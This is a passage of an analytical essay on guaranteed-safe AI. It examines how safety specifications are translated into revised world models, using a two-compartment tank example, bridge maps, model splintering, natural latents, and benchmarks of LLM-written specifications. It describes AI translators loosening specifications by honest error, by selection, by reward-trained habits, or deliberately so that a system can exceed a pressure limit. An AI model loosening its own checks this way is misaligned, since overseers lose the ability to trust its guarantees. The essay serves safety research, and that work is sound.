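# Can AI systems be trusted to translate safety specifications into a revised world model?

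## World models, safety specifications and the need for translation

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They started from the weakness of testing, which can find unsafe behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. For safety-critical AI, the paper calls for the kind of assurance that regulators already demand of aircraft and nuclear plants, with a stated bound on the probability of harm.

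A safety guarantee usually refers to a mathematical model of the world. When that model changes, the safety specification must be rewritten in the new model's terms. An AI system will probably do the rewriting, and it may be the same system that would benefit from a weaker specification.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, with named variables and rules for how they change. A *safety specification* is a formal statement, in those variables, of which outcomes are acceptable. People write it from a *requirement*, a natural-language statement of what they want. The *verifier* is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

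One application that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch is screening DNA orders. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the system to refuse any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or a toxin, and to accept beneficial ones. Verification means establishing that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. The world model allows the specification to cover outcomes, such as people falling ill, whereas without it the specification could constrain only the system's inputs and outputs, for instance through a list of forbidden strings.

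The paper's Definition 3.1 sets a condition for each part. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, which may be a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible outcomes. Which effects the model must cover depends on what the specification mentions, so if the specification loses a clause, the model no longer has to cover the effects that clause was about.

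An appendix gives the definition in symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π, which stands for the AI system, gives a probability distribution over actions for every history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

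Here Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Using a set instead of a single distribution allows for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. A specification ψ takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible set. Because the world model is an input, a ψ written for models over the states S does not define a value for models over a different set of states.

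The verifier's results hold only relative to the world model m and the specification ψ. If the model omits a route by which a sequence becomes dangerous, the product can be dangerous even when the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to discount for an unreliable model in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. The formula does not account for a mistaken specification, and proving that a system satisfies the wrong ψ does not show that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a mistaken specification matters more for systems that are good at optimising, because a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances can stop tracking it once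 a system optimises for the proxy.

The proof itself needs much less trust, because a proof is easier to check than to find. People can let an AI system they do not trust search for a proof, then check the result with a few hundred lines of human-written code. But no program that small can determine whether a specification means what people intended.

### Who writes the model and the specification

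Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. They rank ways of writing a specification by the same criterion, on an independent scale.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of a pool of human judges |
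| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts fully audit | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
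| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that an AI system writes and people audit |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything people might want |

Specifications may need rewriting mainly at levels 2 to 4 of the world-model scale, where the model has explicit variables that a specification can refer to and a later revision can change.

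Level 5 on the specification scale is the one relevant to AI-written rules. An AI system synthesises the components of a specification, people audit all of them, and the components are then combined into the full specification. This level ranks above hand-written rules for limited properties and below hand-written rules for comprehensive ones. The ranking assumes success, so level 5 belongs there only if the audit works. If an auditor misses a weak component, the result is a specification that an AI system wrote and nobody effectively reviewed.

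The paper also predicts that progress in AI will make good specifications easier to produce. AI systems could propose new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate examples on which two candidates give different results. How far people can rely on this help depends partly on whether the system benefits from the answer it gives.

### Why models change, and what happens to the specification

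A deployed system will meet situations that its world model did not foresee. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate and, when they appear, switching to a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. Somebody must then repair the model before normal operation can resume. Some of the methods they discuss also revise the model by design. A learned model can keep training at run time, or start coarse and gain detail as data arrive. A more abstract set of states can make specifications easier to express and verify, but the model loses some accuracy, so designers have reasons both to add detail and to remove it.

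The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, issued a call for proposals titled *Safeguarded AI* in 2024. It asked for "version control" over world models, specifications and proofs, so that a small change to one component would require only small changes elsewhere.

Many revisions to a world model require no change to the specification. For example, a better estimate of how often a pump fails changes a number in the model, and the old specification still applies word for word. But when a revision splits, merges or redefines the model's variables, the specification needs a *translation*, which is a rewriting in the variables of the revised model.

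*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the problem. An ontology here is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model its environment. Programmers define the agent's goal over the states of one ontology. When the agent later adopts a more accurate ontology, the goal may be undefined in it, and the agent then cannot plan until something resolves the crisis. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not fundamental in a quantum-mechanical ontology, and the agent's new model may contain no reference to them.

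De Blanc wrote about utility functions, which assign a number to every state. A safety specification need not take that form, but the same problem arises because both are functions defined on a particular model. Dalrymple and colleagues also count bounded reward functions as a special case of specifications. De Blanc's remedy was to look for a function that maps the new states back to the old ones, so that the agent can apply its old goal. Such a function is now often described as a bridge between the models.

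One way to avoid translation would be to define the goal purely over what the agent perceives, since the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model for much the same reason.

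A thought experiment about diamonds shows that even a precise goal can lose its meaning. Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not about nuclei, build an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They pick diamond because its definition looks exact: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the agent's model, an atom is a basic object with a type, and carbon is type 6, so the agent counts type-6 objects bonded to four others of the same type. Then it discovers nuclear physics. The better model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic object of type 6, so the goal no longer refers to anything.

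Forbidding the agent to abandon its atomic model does not help, because the simplest purely atomic explanation of its observations may be that it is inside a simulation of nuclear physics, run on an enormous computer made of atoms. The agent would then pursue diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation, with unpredictable results in the real one.

Most people would repair the definition without much thought, by defining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and a bond as a sharing of electrons. That definition would include a diamond made of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, the common form, but has two more neutrons and is heavier. The programmers never considered whether such a diamond should count, because their model had no variable for neutrons, so whoever rewrites the definition decides for them.

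When a specification sets a limit instead of a goal, the way its terms are translated can affect safety. If a specification caps how much carbon the agent may turn into diamond, and the translation counts only carbon-12, the agent may make unlimited quantities of carbon-14 diamond. The translation is a *looser specification*, one that accepts states or behaviours which the intended specification would reject. It is well formed, the verifier can check proofs against it, and it gives nearly the same answers as the original on natural diamond, which is almost entirely carbon-12. Undefined terms would stop the process, but a loose translation lets it continue and produce a valid proof that the agent meets the looser specification.

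### Where the work stands

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is building tools for large-scale formal modelling and verification. It originally set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for the work, but the agency later moved that money into the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills without dedicated funding. He wanted AI systems to be able to extend the tools.

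The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), describes fleets of AI agents that produce formally verified artefacts, with proofs potentially several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Ammann, the current director, says that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is funding ways for people to audit them. The programme would also like to see workflows developed in which teams of people and AI systems update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more.

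Ammann's plan assumes that AI agents can do much of this work without people trusting them blindly. How much they can do is left as an open question in the thesis, and depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The current applications are narrower than what the plan aims for. On its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. A separate red team then attacks the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

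### Why the translator will probably be an AI

The *translator* is the AI system that proposes the translation. A human expert could do this instead, and that may be sensible for a small model that changes once a year, but it would work poorly when fleets of agents continually revise large models. The system that introduced a new variable is also the most likely to have a detailed account of what it represents. A person would have to learn the new model before writing the translation independently.

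*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a design in which the same language model refines the specification and writes the world model. In the paper's example, a robot delivering packages in a warehouse must avoid collisions, and a corridor turns out to be blocked, which invalidates part of the original specification. The language model refines the specification, writes a new program to serve as the world model, and submits the program to a verifier. If verification fails, the verifier can return a counterexample, and the language model revises its work. Successful verification can also serve as a reward in the language model's further training.

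Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial of this loop, but the incentive is visible in the design. Writing a better model earns the reward, but so does writing a specification that is easier to satisfy. None of the steps compares the new specification with the one it replaces. Delgrange warns that "specification drift can amplify errors" and asks for reliable detection of inconsistencies, but a specification can be loose without being inconsistent.

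Formal proof is sometimes proposed as a defence against this kind of gaming. According to ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true as long as someone else has fixed the statement to be proved, but a translator chooses that statement.

We therefore need to know which checks on a translation still work when the translator gains from a looser specification. A *round-trip check* translates the new specification back into the old form or into plain language and compares the result with the original. A shared *scenario library* is a set of concrete cases, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, on which people compare the old and new specifications. In *re-approval*, a person signs off the specification again after translation. A formal *conservativity proof*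 shows that the enlarged theory proves no new statement in the old vocabulary. It can be combined with a proof that every state the new specification accepts corresponds to one the old specification accepted.

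## How a specification is carried into a revised world model

A translation starts with two world models and a specification defined only for the older one. Let S and S′ be the sets of states in the old and new models. In the simplest case, the old specification is a rule P that accepts or rejects each state in S. Real specifications often cover whole histories of states and return probabilities, but the main difficulty appears even with rules about single states.

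### Bridge maps and the default translation

A *bridge map* b is a function that assigns to each new-model state the old-model state it corresponds to. It runs backwards, from S′ to S, because the old rule applies only to old states. To judge a new state s′, one applies b to find its old counterpart and then applies the old rule to the counterpart:

P′(s′) = P(b(s′))

The new rule P′ is the *default translation* of P. De Blanc used the same construction for utility functions. Only the choice of b requires judgement. P itself stays the same, and nobody has to reconsider what the rule was for, so the method is easy to automate.

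Suppose an AI system controls the pumps of a storage tank. The old world model has one pressure for the tank, p, and the safety specification is "p is at most 10 bar". Then someone discovers that a partition divides the tank into two compartments whose pressures can differ, so the revised model replaces p with two pressures, p1 and p2. The tank wall can burst in either compartment, so the people who wrote the rule would want neither to exceed 10 bar. The table lists three candidate translations.

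| Candidate | New specification | Bridge map that makes it the default translation | States accepted | Dangerous states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The larger of p1 and p2 is at most 10 | b = max(p1, p2) | 121 | 0 |
| B | The average of p1 and p2 is at most 10 | b = (p1 + p2) / 2 | 231 | 110 |
| C | p1 is at most 10 | b = p1 | 231 | 110 |

The counts are for whole-number pressures from 0 to 20 bar in each compartment, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 states. Candidate A allows 11 values for each compartment, so it accepts 121 states. C restricts only p1, so it accepts 11 × 21 = 231. B requires p1 + p2 to be at most 20, so p2 can take 21 values when p1 is 0, 20 when p1 is 1, and so on down to one when p1 is 20, which is also 231 states in total.

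B and C each accept everything that A accepts, plus 110 of the 320 states in which a wall may burst. Both accept 55 of those states, such as 5 bar in the first compartment and 15 in the second. Only B accepts 15 bar in the first and 5 in the second, and only C accepts 5 in the first and 20 in the second.

When the pressures in the compartments are equal (p1 = p2), all three candidates give the same answer as the old rule, so real data collected under that condition can't distinguish them. A and B also agree when the pressures are 1 bar apart, and first disagree at 9 and 11 bar.

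B and C are both reasonable mistakes. If the compartments have equal volumes and temperatures, opening the partition would bring the whole tank to the average of p1 and p2, so that average could reasonably be called "the pressure of the tank" in the new model. If the tank's only gauge is in the first compartment, the operators have been reading p1 as p all along. With b as the average, the default translation is exactly B. Every step of the derivation is correct, but B accepts 20 bar in one compartment when the other is empty, so a formally faithful translation can be too loose.

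Small decisions about b also matter. If the old model stores pressures only as whole numbers, b has to round an average of 10.5 bar, and rounding down adds 20 dangerous states to the 110.

If b is unrestricted, any rule on the new states can count as a faithful translation of the old specification, provided the old specification accepts at least one state and rejects at least one. For example, if b sends every state where p2 is an odd number to 5 bar and every other state to 15 bar, the default translation of "p is at most 10 bar" is "p2 is an odd number". A proof that a new specification respects a bridge map therefore justifies trusting the specification only to the extent that there are reasons to trust the map.

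### Splitting, merging and redefining a variable

When a revision splits a variable, as the tank revision does, b maps many new states to the same old state, and the default translation must treat them all alike. If b is the average, (10, 10), (5, 15) and (0, 20) all correspond to 10 bar, so the new specification accepts all three. The default translation therefore does not use the added detail that separates a safe tank from a dangerous one.

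Ignoring new detail is sometimes right. In the diamond example, a bridge map that ignores the number of neutrons sends carbon-12 and carbon-14 to the same kind of atom in the old model, so a cap on diamond still covers both. This default works because the number of neutrons is irrelevant to the cap's purpose. In the tank example, the difference between p1 and p2 matters, but nothing in the formula P(b(s′)) distinguishes this case from the diamond example.

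Merging causes the opposite problem. Suppose the engineers later simplify the model to make it faster and keep only the average pressure p. They now have to translate specification A. An average of 10 bar has no single right counterpart in the old model, because it could stand for any of 21 combinations of p1 and p2, and A accepts only one of them, (10, 10).

De Blanc's maps can handle merging because they are stochastic, which means that they return a probability distribution over old states instead of one state. The default translation then gives the probability that the old specification would accept the state, and somebody has to decide how high the probability must be. If every combination of p1 and p2 with the same average is equally likely, there are at least three possible answers:

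- Accept p if at least one combination is acceptable. The new limit is 10 bar.
- Accept p if at least half of the combinations are acceptable. The new limit is 6.5 bar.
- Accept p only if every combination is acceptable. The new limit is 5 bar.

The last option never accepts a state that might be dangerous, but it halves the pressure at which the plant can run, which gives the operators a reason to argue for one of the others.

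Redefinition is harder to notice because the variable keeps its name. Suppose the old rule is "p is at most 10 bar", where p is absolute pressure, and the revised model redefines p as gauge pressure, the pressure above that of the surrounding air (about 1 bar). The bridge map adds 1 to the new value, so the default translation is "p is at most 9 bar". A translator that copies the old rule word for word loosens the specification to allow 11 bar of absolute pressure. The copied rule is well formed, and a reviewer who compares the two texts will find them identical.

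A revised model may also contain states with no old counterpart. Suppose the new tank model includes a state in which the wall has burst and the pressure is therefore low. If b depends only on pressure, it matches this state with a safe old one, and the default translation accepts the burst tank. Leaving b undefined for such states is safer, provided the new specification rejects every state that b does not cover.

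### Choosing a map from the models' predictions

If so much depends on the choice of b, it would help to have a rule for choosing it that leaves the translator little discretion. De Blanc proposed one for a simple class of models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At every step the agent takes an action x, the state changes with probabilities given by a transition matrix Tˣ, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities given by an output matrix A. The two models must have the same possible actions and sensor readings, which give the procedure a fixed basis for comparing them.

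De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for the names, the map should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. The procedure therefore looks for two maps at once. The map φ goes from new states to old ones, and the map de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be a true inverse.

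To test a pair of maps, one predicts the effect of an action in the new model by a detour. Translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold for a detour in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence (D), which is a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimise is:

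Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns there are five cells. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. In that run, the map φ matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. It sent the new second cell to the old second cell, the new fourth cell to the old third, and the new middle cell to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end, as most people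 would expect.

De Blanc's map preserved the goal because the goal concerned an end of the corridor, which the agent's sensors identify. Suppose a safety specification forbids the old third cell because there is a hole in the floor. Under the map, the new fourth cell is forbidden with certainty, while the new middle cell has a 50.3 per cent chance of being acceptable. A specification that accepts any cell more likely than not to be safe would let the agent enter the middle cell.

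The quantity that de Blanc minimises does not contain the utility function or the specification, so a self-interested translator can't adjust the map to suit the rule it would like to have, although it could still choose among the local optima. De Blanc also suggested that programmers might translate a utility function into a family of possible models before switching the agent on. The agent would then have no influence over the translation when it later changed its model.

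But a procedure that ignores the specification may also lose information that the specification depends on. In the tank example, the translation depends heavily on which sensor readings the two models share. If the only reading is a gauge that shows the average pressure, a map that takes the average predicts it perfectly, and the default translation is B. If the readings also include whether the wall has burst, the average is a poor map, because it matches a tank at 5 and 15 bar, which may burst, with a tank at 10 bar in the old model, which should hold. The procedure would then favour a map closer to the maximum. Making sure that both models predict the harm itself can therefore improve the translation.

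De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would be too slow for large models. It also does not cover continuous models or models with time steps of different sizes, so the tank would need some simplification before the method could run on it.

### Refactoring and splintering

Another approach is to detect ambiguous translations and treat them with care. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new model. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he explains that some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The relativistic concept of energy differs from the earlier one but plainly continues it. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors: the physicist's definition, which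 is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and how warm or cold a person feels.

In Armstrong's formalism, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments it covers, and a probability distribution over them. A new model refines an old one if it covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. A map q sends new environments to the old ones they correspond to. It need not cover every new environment, since the new model may describe situations the old one left out.

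A *refactoring* of a reward function R is a new reward function R\* that agrees with R wherever the map applies:

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every new environment e\* that has an old counterpart

R\* can take any value elsewhere. In the tank example, suppose the specification gives a reward of 1 to acceptable states and 0 to the rest, and the old model covered only tanks with the same pressure throughout. Then q applies to the 21 states in which p1 = p2, and a refactoring can accept or reject each of the other 420. There are therefore 2⁴²⁰ possible refactorings, or about 10¹²⁶, including candidates A, B and C.

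Most of the 10¹²⁶ candidates are arbitrary lists of exceptions that nobody would propose. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which have a simple definition in terms of the old reward function and the model's features. The reward function *splinters* if it has no natural refactoring, or if it has several that disagree on environments with a non-zero probability. Adding detail to a model does not always cause splintering. For example, adding a variable for paint colour to the tank model leaves the pressure rule as clear as before. If the partition had holes, p1 would always equal p2, so A, B and C would disagree only on states with zero probability, and the rule would not splinter. The rule does splinter with a solid partition, because the maximum, the average and p1 are all simple and can differ. Choosing the simplest of them would give C.

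The AI system also affects whether unequal pressures have a non-zero probability, because it controls the pumps. States that almost never arise under human operators may become common once the system finds that filling one compartment is the cheapest way to store more gas.

Splintering can go unnoticed when a model changes in small steps. Suppose the original model has one variable, the reading of a gauge in the first compartment, and covers only tanks with an open partition. The first revision adds closed partitions but no new variable, so "the gauge shows at most 10 bar" is the only natural translation. The second revision adds the pressure in the second compartment. The rule already has a meaning for closed partitions, so the natural translation is "p1 is at most 10 bar", which is C. Neither step looked ambiguous, but a direct move from the first model to the third would have shown the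 choice between A, B and C. Armstrong concludes that one should look for splintering relative to the model in which people first defined the reward, not the latest refactoring. For safety specifications, this means keeping the original specification and its world model, and translating from them each time the model is revised.

When a reward function splinters, Armstrong suggests that the AI system ask people for guidance or become more conservative. The conservative course is to accept only what every natural refactoring accepts. In the tank example, this rule is the same as A, since B and C accept every state that A accepts. But if B and C are the only candidates, the combined rule accepts 176 states, 55 of them dangerous. The method depends on having a good candidate, and an AI translator would probably propose the candidates.

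In the interview, Armstrong describes an experiment in which an AI system has to generate several candidates for what its reward might refer to. The system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is then given pictures in which the words and faces don't match, and has to produce the candidates. Even two features can be a human simplification. In pictures of one digit above another identical digit, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of every digit could also be used to distinguish the pictures. Armstrong says that the new, unlabelled pictures show which of these features vary independently in practice.

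Armstrong thinks the formalism may be too general, since it is easy to construct examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which there are too many options. He thinks that how well it works for human values is mostly a question for experiments. He also warns that physics may be a misleading guide, because its concepts tend to have a single clear successor.

### Concepts that are guaranteed to carry over

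Some concepts can't splinter in this way, provided that the two models agree about certain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this holds for latent variables. A model uses these to explain observations without observing them directly, as a model with only gauge readings uses p. The theorem gives conditions under which the user of one model can guarantee that a latent variable Λ will be a function of the latent variables in any other model of the same observations. If Λ is in the old world model and the other model is the revised one, that function is a bridge map for Λ.

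The set-up has two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements at two different places. Both models must give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂. Each model's latent variables must also satisfy *mediation*, meaning that once the latent variables are known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The theorem also requires Λ to satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

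The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Divide the gas into chunks that are small compared with the container but still hold many molecules. The temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. It satisfies mediation because, once it is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

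Λ must carry over because it is a function of M, the latent variables of the new model. By redundancy, one can compute Λ from either X₁ or X₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the two computed values are also independent given M. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of M allows only one value of Λ. The models' shared predictions also determine which value of Λ corresponds to each value of M, so the translator can choose the bridge map for Λ only on states to which the models give zero probability.

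Without further assumptions about the other model, natural latents are also the only latent variables with this guarantee. The other model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, or it could use X₂. For Λ to be a function of the latent variables in every permitted model, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

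Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. Wentworth and Lorell work through the case of a coin with an unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The same side is nearly always more common in both batches, so the redundancy condition fails by only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can work out the more common side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

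The theorem partly answers de Blanc's temperature example. If the agent's new quantum model gives the same predictions for measurements on separate chunks of gas, and explains what those measurements have in common, then temperature is a function of the model's variables. But this covers only the physicist's temperature. If the programmers wanted people in the room to feel comfortable, temperature could still be the wrong variable even if it carried over perfectly.

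The theorem requires both models to agree on the observations, which seriously limits its use for safety specifications. In an undivided tank, pressure is close to being a natural latent. Gauges at the two ends show the same value, and given that value, the motion of molecules at one end reveals almost nothing about the other end. If a closed partition divides the tank, the gauges can show different values. The old model assigns this zero probability and the new model doesn't, so the theorem no longer applies. It still applies to observations made while the pressures were equal, but A, B and C give the same answer in those states anyway.

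The agreement has to be very close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a million-bit channel. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other possibility a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message and the second agent's is empty. A later addition to the post shows that one way of constructing latent variables does bound the mismatch, although the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Safety revisions may well resemble this example, since they often give a realistic probability to a failure that the old model treated as almost impossible.

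Many safety concepts also fail the redundancy condition. Bursting depends on the larger of p1 and p2, which a gauge in one compartment can't determine. Safety rules are often about the worst point in a system, such as one cracked weld or one contaminated vial, and measurements taken elsewhere may contain no trace of it. Sometimes a better choice of observations helps. A crack visible on both an ultrasound scan and an X-ray is redundant across the two images, even if it is invisible from the other end of the tank. Wentworth and Lorell recommend looking for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and using words for those, but they point out that a given set of observations may have no natural latent.

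A more general theory of concepts, Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, may cover concepts that have several parts. It splits a model's latent variables into pieces according to which observations each piece helps to explain. *A summary of condensation* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the theory's agreement result. If two models both meet the theory's conditions perfectly, each piece, taken together with the broader pieces above it, is a function of the matching group in the other model. These conditions are demanding, because it must be possible to work out each piece from any single observation it helps to explain.

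*Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a neural network's concepts could in principle differ so much from a person's that no faithful mapping between them exists, although its author does not expect this. In this worst case there would be no bridge map, and people would have to write a new specification from the natural-language requirement.

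## Why AI translators produce looser specifications, and how often

Candidates B and C in the tank example are both too loose, and an AI translator could produce either of them in four ways. It could make an honest mistake, such as taking "the pressure of the tank" to mean the average. It could write many candidates and keep one that verifies, which favours B and C because they are easier to satisfy than A. Its developers could have rewarded it for successful verification during training, which would encourage a habit of writing easy rules. Or it could choose C deliberately so that it can fill the second compartment past 10 bar.

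The causes of loose translations can reinforce one another. Errors produce loose translations, selection raises their share among the translations people keep, and training on those makes the model more likely to write similar ones. But a remedy for one cause may not address another. A more capable translator should make fewer errors, but any deliberate loosening would be harder to spot.

The measurements so far come from code and mathematics. In program verification, a specification defines which outputs a program may return for each input. In formal mathematics, the statement of a theorem plays the same part, and a proof shows that the statement holds. None of the experiments involved a revised world model, so the error rates don't carry over directly. A translator of safety specifications has the advantage of starting from a formal rule, while most of the models in these experiments started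 from prose. But its task is harder in that a revised world model contains situations the people who wrote the old rule never considered, whereas a programming problem normally settles what should happen for every input.

### Honest error

Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected formal specifications for testing whether AI systems can write programs that provably meet them. When they checked specifications by hand, they found that about a tenth were too weak and a further sixth were poor translations. A poor translation can be too strict or irrelevant, so adding the two figures doesn't give the share of specifications that were too loose.

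Errors become more dangerous when the translator can see the system the specification is supposed to constrain. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models programming-contest problems, each with a C program written to solve it, and asked for formal specifications. In 903 cases the program was wrong, but the researchers did not tell the models. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a faulty program.

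Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a well-formed specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. The table shows how the tests classed all the well-formed specifications.

| Model | Well formed | Faithful | Verified, copies the fault | Verified, too weak | Unfaithful, but did not verify | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 27 | 6 | 156 | 303 |
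| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 48 | 35 | 103 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 36 | 33 | 109 | 116 |

Of the 1,730 well-formed specifications, 185, or about 11 per cent, let a faulty program pass. In 111 of those cases, the specification described what the program did instead of what the problem required. The other 74 were too weak. These labels are approximate because they come from running each specification on up to 40 test cases. They agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150.

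The same mistake could happen with the tank. Suppose the existing controller regulates only the first compartment, because the operators installed it before anyone knew about the partition. A translator that reads the controller's code to learn what "pressure" means will see only p1 and write candidate C. The verifier will then correctly confirm that the controller meets C, but this doesn't show that the second compartment is safe.

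GPT-5.5 could often recognise the faulty programs when it reasoned in plain language. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model describes a program's state in words at each step, then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 used this method to accept 87.5 per cent of the correct programs and only 6.4 per cent of the faulty ones. Its formal specifications therefore did not reliably capture requirements that it could often apply when reasoning in words. The comparison somewhat favours HoarePrompt, which used more than four times as many tokens.

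Results look much better when the program is correct and the task is simple. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description and a correct program for each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and asked them to write specifications. A language model then tried to prove that each specification accepted the right output in all of several hundred test cases per problem. It also looked for a proof that the specification accepted any of ten wrong outputs.

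Across the six models, 107 specifications passed all the tests with right outputs, and the prover could not show that any of them accepted a wrong output. That is encouraging, because those tests don't filter out loose specifications, and even a specification that accepts everything would pass them. But zero cases out of 107 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, and nobody used a proof to check the language model's judgements that a specification rejected a wrong output.

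The prover succeeded on only 28 per cent of the specifications written by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it also succeeded on only 30 per cent of those written by human experts. Many of the failures therefore reflect difficult proofs or syntax errors rather than a misunderstanding of the problem.

The two experiments differ in programming language, problem difficulty and other ways, so they can't show exactly how much harm a faulty program does. They do suggest that a translator's accuracy on correct systems is a poor guide to its accuracy on unsafe ones, where accuracy matters most. More capable models may help. Of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications, 4.5 per cent let a faulty program pass, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's. But GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications across all the faulty programs was only 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.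 Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better on both measures.

### Selection

Even if a translator makes specifications too strict as often as too loose, the translations that get accepted can still be too loose more often. People tend to notice when an error makes a specification too strict, because the proof fails or the plant can't run, whereas an error that makes it too loose helps the proof succeed.

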